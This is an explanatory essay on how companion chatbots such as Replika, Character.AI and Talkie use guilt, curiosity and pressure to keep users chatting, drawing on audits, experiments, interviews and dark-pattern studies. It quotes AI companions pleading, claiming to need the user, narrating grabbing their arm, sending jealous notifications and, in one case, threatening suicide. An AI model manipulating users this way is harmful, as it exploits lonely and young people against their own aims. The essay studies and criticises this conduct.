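# Openly Disclosed Exploitation of Emotional Vulnerabilities by Companion and Engagement AI

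## Companion apps, emotional appeals and the basic terms

A companion AI is a chatbot that a firm offers as a friend, partner or confidant for an ongoing relationship. Some users say goodbye before they close the app, and sometimes the chatbot's reply is a plea to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) staged one such exchange using a reply they had found on a real app. When the user writes "I'm going to head off now", the chatbot replies "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" A farewell appeal is an emotional message that arrives when a user announces they are leaving and that tends to keep them in the conversation.

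Nothing about this message seems hidden. The user knows they are talking to a program, and can read the whole plea, see its purpose, and close the app anyway. Yet many people would call it manipulation, and participants in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues rated such messages as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. This is puzzling if manipulation has to be hidden from its target, as some philosophers think. Either the message is not manipulation, or something other than concealment makes it so.

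### What the apps are and who uses them

The best-known companion apps include Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Replika gives each user a single companion, while the others offer a large cast of characters. De Freitas and colleagues distinguish all of them from voice assistants such as Siri because the firms market an emotional bond rather than help with errands.

Engagement AI is a wider category that includes any AI system its maker has tuned to increase how long or how often people use a product. One example is the program that picks the next video in a social media feed. A general-purpose assistant would also count if its developer trained it to keep conversations going. Even if nobody scripts clingy messages, training a chatbot on the answers users like best may lead it to flatter users and agree too easily, which researchers call sycophancy, and flattery can keep people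 talking. Companion AI and engagement AI overlap a great deal but are not the same. Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation (a company legally committed to some social purpose besides profit), sold no premium add-ons when De Freitas and colleagues examined it, so its maker had less to gain from long sessions.

Estimates of how many people use companion AI depend heavily on how surveys define it. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a May 2026 Elon University survey, puts the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Its definition is broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. Only 20% of this group had turned to a chatbot because they felt lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. Those who did so because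 they felt lonely make up about 5% of adults online, close to the 4% of US adults who reported using chatbots for companionship in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (February 2026). In the same report, 10% reported using them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the shares were higher, at 7% for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

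Other polls give higher numbers. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that, of a thousand adults asked whether they had ever used such apps, 35% said yes and 8% called themselves frequent users. Estimates for teenagers vary even more. The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) covered a survey in which nearly three in four had used an AI companion and more than half were regular users. A few months later, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* found that 16% of those aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The gap is probably due more to differences in the questions than to differences among the teenagers. The safest reading is that a small minority of adults use chatbots for companionship in the full sense, the share is higher among young people, and a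 much larger group has tried it.

Much of this happens outside the companion apps. In the Elon survey, 83% of the "AI companion users" had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI. People can come to see a chatbot as a friend even if it isn't marketed as one. In this group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and 27% said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking.

### Why time spent is worth money

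The people who do use dedicated companion apps spend a lot of time on them. Americans spent about 705 million hours on these apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 580 million a year earlier, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower reported by DatingNews, a trade site. They spent 280 million hours on dating and social discovery apps. Sensor Tower attributed the difference to dating apps losing users after a successful match, whereas an AI companion offers a relationship that continues. Character.AI's chief executive had earlier said that its users averaged 80 minutes a day, compared with 70 for Instagram, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

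Firms turn those hours into income through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, often in combination. Advertisers pay when a user sees or clicks an advertisement, and a longer session has room for more of them. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee however long they chat, but those who chat every evening are more likely to renew. In-app purchases are credits or virtual items to spend inside the app, which are useful only to people who keep coming back. Many firms start with free access. Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue* describes how Character.AI lets anyone chat for free, then converts its heaviest users, who already have the habit, to a plan at $9.99 a month.

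MiniMax, the Chinese AI company behind Talkie (called Xingye in China), published its accounts in a draft document for a Hong Kong stock market listing. Between January and September 2025, the app averaged about 20 million monthly users and brought in $18.75 million. Advertising supplied $11.2 million of that, subscriptions $6.6 million and in-app top-ups just under $1 million. About 1.4 million users paid anything over the nine months. The great majority, who paid nothing, could earn the company money only by looking at advertisements. MiniMax told investors that it expected advertising income to continue "as our user base and engagement levels expand".

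More use does not always mean more profit. Each reply takes computing power, and running the models accounted for more than 90% of MiniMax's cost of sales in every year it reported. A flat-fee subscriber who talks all night may lose the firm money that night. Talkie's revenue over nine months was also less than a dollar per monthly user. Such a firm needs people to keep using the app regularly, see the advertisements and eventually pay. A major threat to it is churn, the industry's word for users leaving and not returning.

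This is why a user's goodbye matters commercially. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School described a farewell as a "voluntary signal" that the user is about to leave, and as a moment that a company earning money from engagement is tempted to use. A website has to infer when a visitor is losing interest, whereas a companion app receives a written goodbye while there is still time to send another message. This commercial motive doesn't prove that a firm planned any particular plea for the user to stay, but it does explain why a firm might be slow to remove one.

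### Loneliness, guilt and the fear of missing out

An emotional vulnerability is a feeling or need, lasting or momentary, that makes a person easier to influence against their own aims. Such vulnerabilities are not defects, since almost everyone has the three that matter most for companion AI, and they are useful in most of life.

Loneliness is the painful sense of having less company, or less closeness, than one wants. It pushes people to seek contact and hold on to it. A lonely person therefore has a strong reason to open a companion app and little reason to close it, because closing it means being alone again. In the Elon survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and one respondent, isolated by poor health, reported relying on it for social needs. Earlier work by De Freitas and co-authors found that talking to an AI companion can ease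 loneliness, largely because people feel heard. This makes the ethics harder, since the product meets the same need that exposes users to pressure.

Guilt is the unpleasant feeling of having wronged someone or let them down. It moves people to apologise, make it up to the other person, or drop the plan that caused the hurt. A guilt appeal suggests that the user wrongs or hurts someone by not complying. For example, "I exist solely for you" presents leaving as abandonment and staying as the way to put things right. People can feel this guilt even if they doubt that software can be a victim. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and people who believe that something cares about them can easily feel that they might let it down. De Freitas and colleagues note that psychologists find guilt mostly in close relationships, so a guilt appeal should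 be more effective from a long-standing companion than from a stranger. Manners add to the pressure, because people usually negotiate their goodbyes and consider it rude to walk out on someone who has just asked a question.

Fear of missing out (FOMO) is the worry that one will miss something worth having. A FOMO appeal suggests that the user will miss something by leaving. In one example reprinted by the Harvard Gazette, the chatbot mentions a selfie it took that day and asks whether the user wants to see it. The appeal relies partly on curiosity. People are bothered by knowing that there is something they don't know, and the quickest way to find out is to stay for one more message. That seems like a small commitment, but whether it remains small depends on what the next message contains.

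Loneliness is usually present before the user opens the app, but guilt and FOMO may arise only when the farewell appeal produces them, seconds before they help keep the user in the conversation. Even a cheerful person with plenty of friends who firmly intends to go to bed can be briefly vulnerable. The feelings also compound, because someone with few other friends has more to lose from offending the companion.

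### Five ways of getting someone to stay

The puzzle about farewell appeals depends on a few words that people use loosely in everyday speech. It helps to use a single example, in which Mia wants to leave a party and Tom, the host, wants her to stay.

Persuasion here means giving someone reasons they can weigh for themselves. Suppose Tom truthfully tells Mia that an old friend of hers is arriving in ten minutes. He may well stir her feelings, but he has given her a fact that bears on her choice.

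Deception is intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief. Tom tells Mia that the trains have stopped when he knows they are running.

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Tom coerces her by locking the door, or by threatening to send her private photographs to her employer if she leaves.

Manipulation is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do what they were not at first inclined to do. Persuasion and coercion can do this too, so philosophers usually define manipulation by contrast with them. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013), for example, treats it as a way of influencing behaviour that is distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Most people would say that Tom manipulates Mia if he sighs and tells her to go ahead and leave him alone on his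 birthday, like everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that are commonly called manipulative, including guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging and emotional blackmail. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these tactics have in common, and about whether every influence that falls between reasons and threats counts as manipulation. The word usually implies blame, but a guilt trip may be acceptable when it is used on someone who is about to do something seriously wrong.

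Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a person. Tom knows that Mia dreads going back to an empty flat, so he lets her stay late every week on condition that she cleans up after his guests. His use of her loneliness seems wrong even though he has not lied to her or threatened her, she understands the bargain, and she may be better off with it than without it.

A single message can fall under several of these headings. If a chatbot's plea leads a user to believe that the chatbot will suffer when the conversation ends, and the firm intended this, the plea is deceptive and also uses guilt to pressure the user. If the user doesn't believe it, the plea may not be deceptive, but it can still pressure them. Coercion is the least likely of these headings to fit an ordinary farewell appeal, because the user can still close the app.

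### The two questions

Disclosure is the standard remedy for hidden influence, and it can be partial or full. It may cover a system's nature (this is a machine), its purpose (the firm wants you to stay), its technique (this message is meant to make you feel guilty) or its likely effect (messages like this keep people talking). A fully disclosed appeal is an emotional appeal accompanied by a true statement of its purpose, technique and likely effect. For example, the plea from the opening exchange could appear with this line beneath it: "We show this message to make you feel guilty about leaving, so that you will use the app for longer, and it often works."

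Does that line remove what was wrong with the plea? And if the plea still works on a user who has read and understood the line, is it still manipulation, or must manipulation be hidden? Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could conclude that the labelled plea is not manipulation and still condemn it for exploiting a lonely person. Someone else could think that the labelled plea is still manipulation but that an adult who has read the label and carries on has no grounds for complaint.

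## What companion apps say when users leave, and what it does

How much these two questions matter depends on how often companion apps send such messages and whether the messages change what people do. Most of the evidence on both points comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who collected replies from six apps and then tested the main kinds on paid participants.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching three sets of chat logs for sixty farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008, in 11.5% of those on Flourish, and in 12% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness. Users who were more absorbed in a chat, judging by its length, were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half of the longest conversations contained a farewell.

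### Six apps and 1,200 goodbyes

For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time, so the companion had no history with the user. Only the apps' side of these exchanges was real, although the phrase "real farewells" appears in the paper's abstract. Two of the researchers then read the replies and marked those they judged emotionally manipulative.

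They marked 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, the wellness app. The paper's headline figure of 37.4%, or 374 replies out of 1,000, is the average over the five apps other than Flourish. The average over all six is 31%. Neither average is a reliable guide to an individual app, since manipulative replies were more than four times as common on PolyBuzz as on Chai.

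The paper sorts the 374 replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common, premature exit, appeared in 128 replies and makes users feel that they are leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Emotional neglect, the plainest appeal to guilt, appeared in 79 and implies that leaving hurts the chatbot ("I exist solely for you"). In 74 replies, the chatbot pressed the user with questions that seemed to demand an answer. Appeals to the fear of missing out appeared in 58. In 50, the chatbot wrote as though the user could not leave without its permission, for instance by narrating that it had grabbed the user's arm. In 12, it continued as if the user had not said goodbye.

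These numbers depend on human judgement about what counts as manipulation. The two coders agreed almost every time, but they had worked out the categories together, and other readers might classify the messages differently. A fond host might also say "You're leaving already?", for example. If premature exit messages like this one don't count as manipulation, the rate for the five apps falls from 37% to roughly a quarter, which is still high after only four messages.

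### What the replies did in an experiment

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. When the time was up, each participant chose and sent one of three ready-made goodbyes. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to six groups, which determined Jessie's reply. One group got a neutral goodbye wishing them a calm and peaceful day. The other five got replies taken from the audit, one for each tactic except ignoring the farewell. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra minutes but did not say so beforehand, so participants had no financial reason to stay.

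All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did, and people who got them also wrote more. The averages were:

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| FOMO appeal ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physical restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
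| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The abstract puts the gain at "up to 14×". People who got the FOMO appeal sent about 16 times as many messages as people who got the neutral goodbye (3.60 versus 0.23). The 14 matches the increase, since the 3.37 extra messages are between 14 and 15 times 0.23. The same is true of the paper's other multiples, which are reported as 5 times longer in the chat and 6 times more words, where the plain ratios are about 6 and 7.

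By either measure, the multiple is large mainly because the baseline is so low. An average of 0.23 messages means that fewer than a quarter of the neutral group wrote anything more. The FOMO appeal added 82 seconds and three or four messages of about five words each. That is not much for one person on one evening, but it could be worth a good deal to a firm with millions of users, particularly if something in those 82 seconds draws some of them back into a long conversation.

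The FOMO result is hard to carry over to the apps for two reasons. First, the experiment compared the FOMO appeal with a neutral goodbye, which closes the conversation, so some of the gap may come from people having something to answer when they are told there is "one more thing". A friendly reply that ended in an honest question might also have kept people, but the experiment had no such group. Second, the FOMO appeal was fairly rare in the audit, at 58 replies in 1,000. Users are more likely to meet premature exit or a guilt appeal, which had the smallest effects of the five tactics, though both still more than doubled the time people stayed.

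### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how enjoyable it had seemed to go on talking. The researchers used a mediation analysis to check whether a message raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity accounted for part of the FOMO appeal's effect on time spent, messages sent and words written. Anger accounted for part of every tactic's effect on messages and words, but not on time, which fits people sending an angry reply and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of the effects. The guilt appeal seems to have reduced curiosity, perhaps because neediness put people off.

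This kind of analysis is weaker than the experiment around it. The researchers randomised the messages but not the feelings, and participants rated their feelings after the chat, when someone who had stayed for five minutes might conclude that they must have been curious. A later experiment with 1,160 people gives firmer evidence because it directly compares randomised groups. On a 100-point scale, people who got a FOMO appeal scored 15 to 18 points higher on curiosity than people who got a neutral goodbye. Their enjoyment scores were practically the same, so the appeal didn't make the prospect of more chat any more pleasant. This matters for the ethics, since a firm could otherwise reply that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

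The participants' replies show what the extra engagement consisted of. Two of the authors read 250 conversations, 50 for each appeal, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. Participants answered politely in 43%, out of curiosity in 31%, and with annoyance or discomfort in 15%. A reply could fall into more than one category. After the FOMO appeal, all 50 participants showed curiosity, usually by asking what the one more thing was. After the other appeals, much of the engagement consisted of people trying to leave. When the chatbot asked one participant whether it mattered to them at all, they assured it that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care. Another participant offered to come back after eight that evening after the chatbot narrated grabbing their arm.

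More than half of the people who replied to "I exist solely for you" did so politely, yet people's guilt ratings did little to explain what they did. The ratings covered remorse, regret and the wish to apologise. People may say goodbye politely without feeling any of these, much as they say "sorry" to a stranger who has bumped into them. If so, a guilt appeal can work a little even on someone who feels no guilt.

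A newer summary of the research, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), adds that curiosity does less to keep people in the chat when they think the message is meant to manipulate them. De Freitas and his co-authors call this a cognitive defence. Other researchers have run experiments on whether a warning can trigger it.

### Tactics that people notice and tactics that they mind

If people resist manipulation when they recognise it, they might also turn against the firm. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an app from a made-up company, Companiona. The user said they were leaving, and the chatbot replied with either one of the five appeals or "Okay. That's all for now". Participants then rated the reply and how likely they would be to stop using the app.

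Participants rated all five appeals as more manipulative than the plain answer, but only three made them more inclined to quit the app. On a 100-point scale, intention to quit averaged 46 after the plain answer. It averaged 43 after the FOMO appeal, a difference well within chance, and 48 after the premature exit appeal, which was not a measurable increase either. It rose to 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after the guilt appeal and 74 after physical restraint. Participants' readiness to warn others about the app followed the same pattern.

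Karpas, an audio producer, discussed the same point with De Freitas in the summer of 2026 in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. Karpas (2026) says heavy-handed tactics such as guilt and coercion work less well because people know when someone is pressuring them. De Freitas added that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation in the form of FOMO. The ratings support only a milder version of this. People did detect something manipulative in the FOMO appeal when they were shown it and asked about manipulation. They may well miss it in the middle of a chat, but they also seem not to mind it much when they notice it. Subtlety alone also doesn't make a tactic effective. Physical restraint, the least subtle of the five tactics, kept people longer than any other except the FOMO appeal, and premature exit, a mild tactic, was among the least effective.

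So users' resentment of a tactic doesn't depend only on how visible the manipulation is. In the study, perceived manipulation was the most consistent predictor of wanting to quit, but the tone of a message mattered too, and a friendly tone may have protected the FOMO appeal. A firm that watches its cancellations would therefore have reason to drop the arm-grabbing and the pleading, but not the FOMO appeal ("one more thing"), which keeps people longest without losing their goodwill.

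These results show only what people said they would do with a fictional app after reading two lines of dialogue. But people also disliked needier messages outside the survey. After the experiment with Jessie, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others described the chatbot as clingy and possessive. Several said it reminded them of a bad friend or a former partner.

### Months instead of minutes

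The participants in these experiments were paid and had no history with the chatbot, whereas people who receive such messages at home may have talked to the same companion every night for a year. Earlier work by De Freitas, mentioned in the Harvard Gazette, found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

The experiment with 1,160 people partly tested whether acquaintance matters. Half of the participants chatted for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15, and within each half some got a FOMO appeal and others a neutral goodbye. The appeal worked equally well after either length of chat. This shows that a FOMO appeal needs no relationship behind it, which makes sense if it works through curiosity. The experiment provides little evidence about guilt, because the researchers did not test a guilt appeal and 15 minutes with a stranger is no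 more of a relationship than 5. They suggest that guilt could have more effect after longer or more intimate contact.

Interviews with people who have had such contact suggest the same. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed at length 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Some of the relationships had lasted about a month and others more than a year. Thirteen participants also shared extracts from their chats. Six had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, rather than a companion app.

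Many of the users described a companion that seemed to need looking after. One young man told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. A young woman said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. She knew that some of his messages might be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but she still felt responsible, and thought that a companion might fear being ignored and might feel alive only while the user was talking to it.

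These partings were harder than any in the experiments. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When another woman wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it wrote that it would kill itself if she did. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Such a threat is closer to coercion than a companion narrating that it grabs the user's arm, because a user who even half believes the threat may feel she has no acceptable way to leave.

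Chen and Hiniker also describe a participant whose companion would quarrel with her and block her, and she had to win him back. The app allowed a fixed number of free messages a day. During an argument she used them up quickly and then had to pay for more.

Interviews with sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited them through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some because they had already posted about their relationships. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. There was no comparison group, so the study cannot show how much longer a given plea made anyone stay. But the interviews show why the lack of guilt among people who had known Jessie for fifteen minutes is weak evidence about people who say "I love you" to a companion every morning.

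### Messages that arrive when the app is closed

Companion apps appeal to users who are saying goodbye, and they also message people who have already left. While one woman in Chen and Hiniker's study was visiting her boyfriend in another city, her companion began sending notifications to her phone, asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One notification read "I could be better".

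In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five popular apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they followed a script to test each app on a newly reset phone, first as a free user and then as a paying one. They also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then reopened it. At least two researchers reviewed the recordings of each app and marked its dark patterns, which are designs that serve the firm at the user's expense.

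All five apps nudged users to come back regularly. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave in-app currency for the first visit of each day, similar to the "streaks" that other apps use to reward unbroken daily use. Linky and Paradot also gave it to users who switched on notifications. Linky then sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Some nudges were emotional, such as a character expressing worry because the user had been away. Three of the apps assigned the relationship a level, which rose as the user did more and unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".

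The researchers also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" and said how much it would miss them. Linky's and Replika's characters asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's character sent a faintly reproachful message in which it walked away. Paradot produced only a picture of its character with a blank face. These are single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way, but the mix resembles what De Freitas and colleagues found with many more goodbyes. The replies also extend the evidence from users leaving for the night to users leaving permanently.

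There is much less evidence on how these notifications and rewards affect people. Rauh and colleagues studied the apps, not their users, and saw only the first days of use. Their annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a feature was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing, for example when an app rewarded users with currency for inviting friends. The figures from the Jessie experiment shouldn't be applied to notifications. Someone who gets a notification has already left the app and can ignore the message without being rude, so a worried message may have less effect than the same words would as the user is leaving. But notifications can arrive every day, perhaps when the user is alone. An experiment that switched these messages off for some users and left them on for others would show their effect, and the firms are best placed to run one.

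### Designed or learned?

De Freitas and colleagues say they do not know how replies such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" arise, and the evidence doesn't show that a product manager scripted them. The possible causes they mention are instructions from developers, training that optimises the model for some target, and side effects of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a general model to a product). They also do not know whether the designers realise how common the replies are.

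A language model could produce such a plea without anyone asking for it. It has learned from human writing, in which lovers and lonely friends often beg each other to stay, so it may do the same when a firm tells it to act as a devoted partner. Character.AI also hosts millions of characters created by its users, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will respond jealously when someone says goodbye. The companion that threatened suicide was one of these user-made characters, which another user had modelled on a character with a mental illness from a book.

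The differences between apps suggest that these replies are not purely accidental. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) accept that such patterns can emerge from a model's behaviour without any intent to deceive. But they argue that when one platform has a pattern and another lacks it, design choices probably helped create it, even if nobody chose the particular reply. The audit fits this argument, since Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, which shows that a companion can respond to a farewell without pressure. Replika's 31% is also hard to attribute to users who write possessive characters, because Replika offers a single companion of its own.

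This falls short of proof. The apps differ in their models, characters and audiences as well as their makers' aims, and the comparison includes only one wellness app. Joshi and colleagues also point out that further training does not always correct a model, so a pattern may persist even in an app whose developer is trying to remove it. A firm could also aim for longer sessions and end up with pleading messages it never chose. If it compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever has the longer sessions, and one version holds users a little longer by pleading a little more, the firm will keep that version, although nobody there wrote a plea or perhaps even read one.

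A firm can say that it did not foresee everything its model would write, but it cannot easily say this about notifications and rewards. A model may write an "I miss you" message, but someone has to build the system that sends it to a phone after so many hours of silence. Someone also has to build the daily reward for logging in, or the four settings a user must find to quiet the app. Rauh and colleagues traced 67 of the features that made the characters seem human to the interface and 84 to text from the model, and could not separate the two in another 20.

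Whether a firm planned these replies affects what it can be accused of. Deception requires intent, so whether "I need you" could count as the firm's lie depends partly on whether the firm meant users to believe it. Exploitation is easier to establish, because a firm can take unfair advantage of a reply it never planned if it learns what the reply does and leaves it in place. De Freitas and colleagues published their audit in 2025 and named the apps, so ignorance is a poor excuse for any of those firms whose chatbots still respond to goodbyes this way.

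## What an open appeal discloses and what it leaves hidden

A user can read every word of a farewell appeal and still not know who chose the words or why they appeared at that moment. Calling an appeal "open" is therefore vague unless it is clear which facts about it the user knows.

### Five facts about an appeal

The most basic fact is that the speaker is an AI, but a user may accept that a companion is not human and still suspect that it has feelings. The user may also not realise that the message is an appeal, meaning an attempt to change what they are about to do. "Please don't leave" is clearly an appeal, but "I want to say one more thing" sounds like ordinary conversation.

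The other three are whose interest the message serves, why the firm chose this technique, and how it is likely to affect users in general or this particular user.

Knowing some of these facts doesn't reveal the others. Suppose a shop assistant wears a badge that reads "I work on commission". A customer who sees it knows whose interest the assistant's advice may serve, but doesn't learn that the shop trains its staff to say "that's the last one in your size", or that this sentence doubles sales.

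### What the apps tell their users

Companion firms are most open about telling users that they are talking to an AI. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) quotes a notice that Character.AI put in the box where users type: "everything Characters say is made up." On one help page, Replika describes its companion as "100% artificial intelligence" and explains that the replies come from language models and scripted dialogue. On another, the firm says the companion has no thoughts, feelings or self-awareness. If a companion claims to be sentient, Replika explains, "It's not lying", but the claim may have no basis in fact, because the companion is trained to give replies that feel realistic.

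Character.AI's users see its notice as they type, but Replika's users have to look for a help page. Replika's users are more likely to have seen its homepage, where the firm has advertised "The AI companion who cares" and promised that it is "Always on your side" (Monti et al., 2026). Someone who read both pages could reasonably be unsure which to believe.

De Freitas and colleagues list the other apps' Google Play slogans, most of which openly mention AI. PolyBuzz offered "AI character chats", Talkie an "AI-Powered Universe" and Chai a "Social AI platform". Flourish called itself a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", with no mention of AI, and it was the only app that never pressed a departing user to stay. So a clear AI label doesn't indicate how an app will respond when a user says goodbye. Users may also already know what the label discloses. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy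 and Technology, told Karpas that very few users don't know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing it doesn't change how their brains respond.

Firms are less direct about their own interest. Replika's *Privacy Policy* has a table of the firm's purposes for using personal data. One is "product analytics", which covers subscriptions, the use of features and retention (whether users stay with the product). The firm also says it may ask new users about their relationships and what has been on their mind lately, to personalise the companion. A patient reader could work out that Replika tracks whether people stay and knows something about their troubles. The table does not connect either fact with what the companion writes when someone says goodbye. Nor is it evidence that the firm uses this information to tune the companion's farewells, since Replika states that its analytics never include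 the content of conversations.

Investors get a plainer account of how engagement brings in money, as in MiniMax's listing document, but few people read a stock market filing before chatting with an AI companion.

Of these statements, Replika's remark about realistic replies comes closest to explaining a technique, but it concerns claims of sentience rather than pleas to stay. The farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues quote include no explanation of why the user is seeing them or how well they work.

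### Are the appeals lies?

Some farewell appeals contain false statements, but it is harder to say what is wrong with those that hardly state anything.

The two claims in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" are false if taken literally. The same language model answers many other people, and needing someone would require feelings that Replika itself says its companion lacks. The first claim is more defensible if "I" means the companion's memory and personality, which belong to one user's account, but "I need you" is defensible only if "I" means the company. "Please don't leave" is a request, so it is neither true nor false, but it can be insincere. It expresses a wish that, by Replika's own account, the companion does not have.

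"Before you go, I want to say one more thing" could turn out to be true if the user asks what it is and the chatbot answers. But a language model normally composes each reply after the user's message arrives, so the user is usually curious about something that has not yet been written and will be only if they ask. The offer to show a selfie "I took" today is partly false, because the chatbot took no photograph, though the app may well be able to generate one.

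"You're leaving already?" is barely a claim. It assumes that the user is leaving, which is true, and implies that this is too soon, which is a matter of opinion. "I didn't even get an answer!" is a claim, but De Freitas and colleagues sent it to a whole group of participants whether or not Jessie had an unanswered question, so it could be true for some and false for others. Nobody could mistake the message in which Jessie grabs the user's arm for a report of something that happened.

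The false statements don't seem to be why people stayed in the chat, since people who had just met Jessie stayed no longer after "I need you" than after "You're leaving already?" A firm could remove every false statement from its farewells and still keep a version of the "one more thing" line, which was the most effective.

### Companions as fictional characters

Even a chatbot's false statements may not be lies. An actor who cries "I need you" on stage is not deceiving the audience, and several philosophers think conversations with chatbots work in a similar way.

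They build on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which people engage with fiction much as children play, using objects as props that determine what they should imagine. In a game of doctors, a cup becomes a stethoscope. The text of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* is also a prop, which makes it true in the story that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applied this theory to machines, arguing that a chatbot's outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". No one means anything by the words, but users can treat them as though someone did.

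Mallory was thinking mainly of people who use chatbots to learn things. In that kind of make-believe, people care more about the props than the story. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives the example of someone who imagines the hunter Orion to pick out a group of stars. Most companion users, however, care about the story, and Voinea and colleagues extend the theory to them. They describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a possessive but sweet boyfriend called Leo. She supplied his personality and some facts about her life, and the chatbot added other details, including two other lovers. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said. Another woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels.

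The theory explains how a person can love a chatbot without being deluded, just as someone watching a horror film about snakes feels afraid without believing there are snakes in the cinema. It also explains why people can usually switch a chatbot off without feeling bad. Users know that "little is at stake, morally speaking", says the philosopher Tom Roberts in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. This fits one participant's reply to the guilt appeal in the Jessie experiment: "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

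If this is right, "I need you" is a line in a story that the user chose to join, and the firm lies no more than a novelist does. The "one more thing" message would be a cliffhanger, which serial writers have long used to sell the next instalment. Readers know what cliffhangers are for, and few feel wronged by them.

Two papers dispute the starting point. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) objects that the theory treats an advanced chatbot as merely a better prop than a pocket calculator, when the two differ in kind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the characters in these chats are unlike Frodo Baggins because they and their minds emerge as user and model each try to predict the other. On that view, it is less obvious that "I need you" is mere pretence. But a firm that relied on this defence would have to say that its companion really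 does suffer when users leave, which would raise far more serious questions than whether the plea is pretence.

### Where the pretence gives way

The comparison with novels is weakest when the user says goodbye. A user who writes "I'm going to head off now" is usually leaving for a real reason, such as going to bed or catching a train, rather than making a move in the story. A reply in character treats this real decision as part of the plot. It is as if an actor saw someone in the audience get up to leave and came down from the stage to beg them to stay. The audience member would know that the actor was still playing a part, but would still be embarrassed and delayed.

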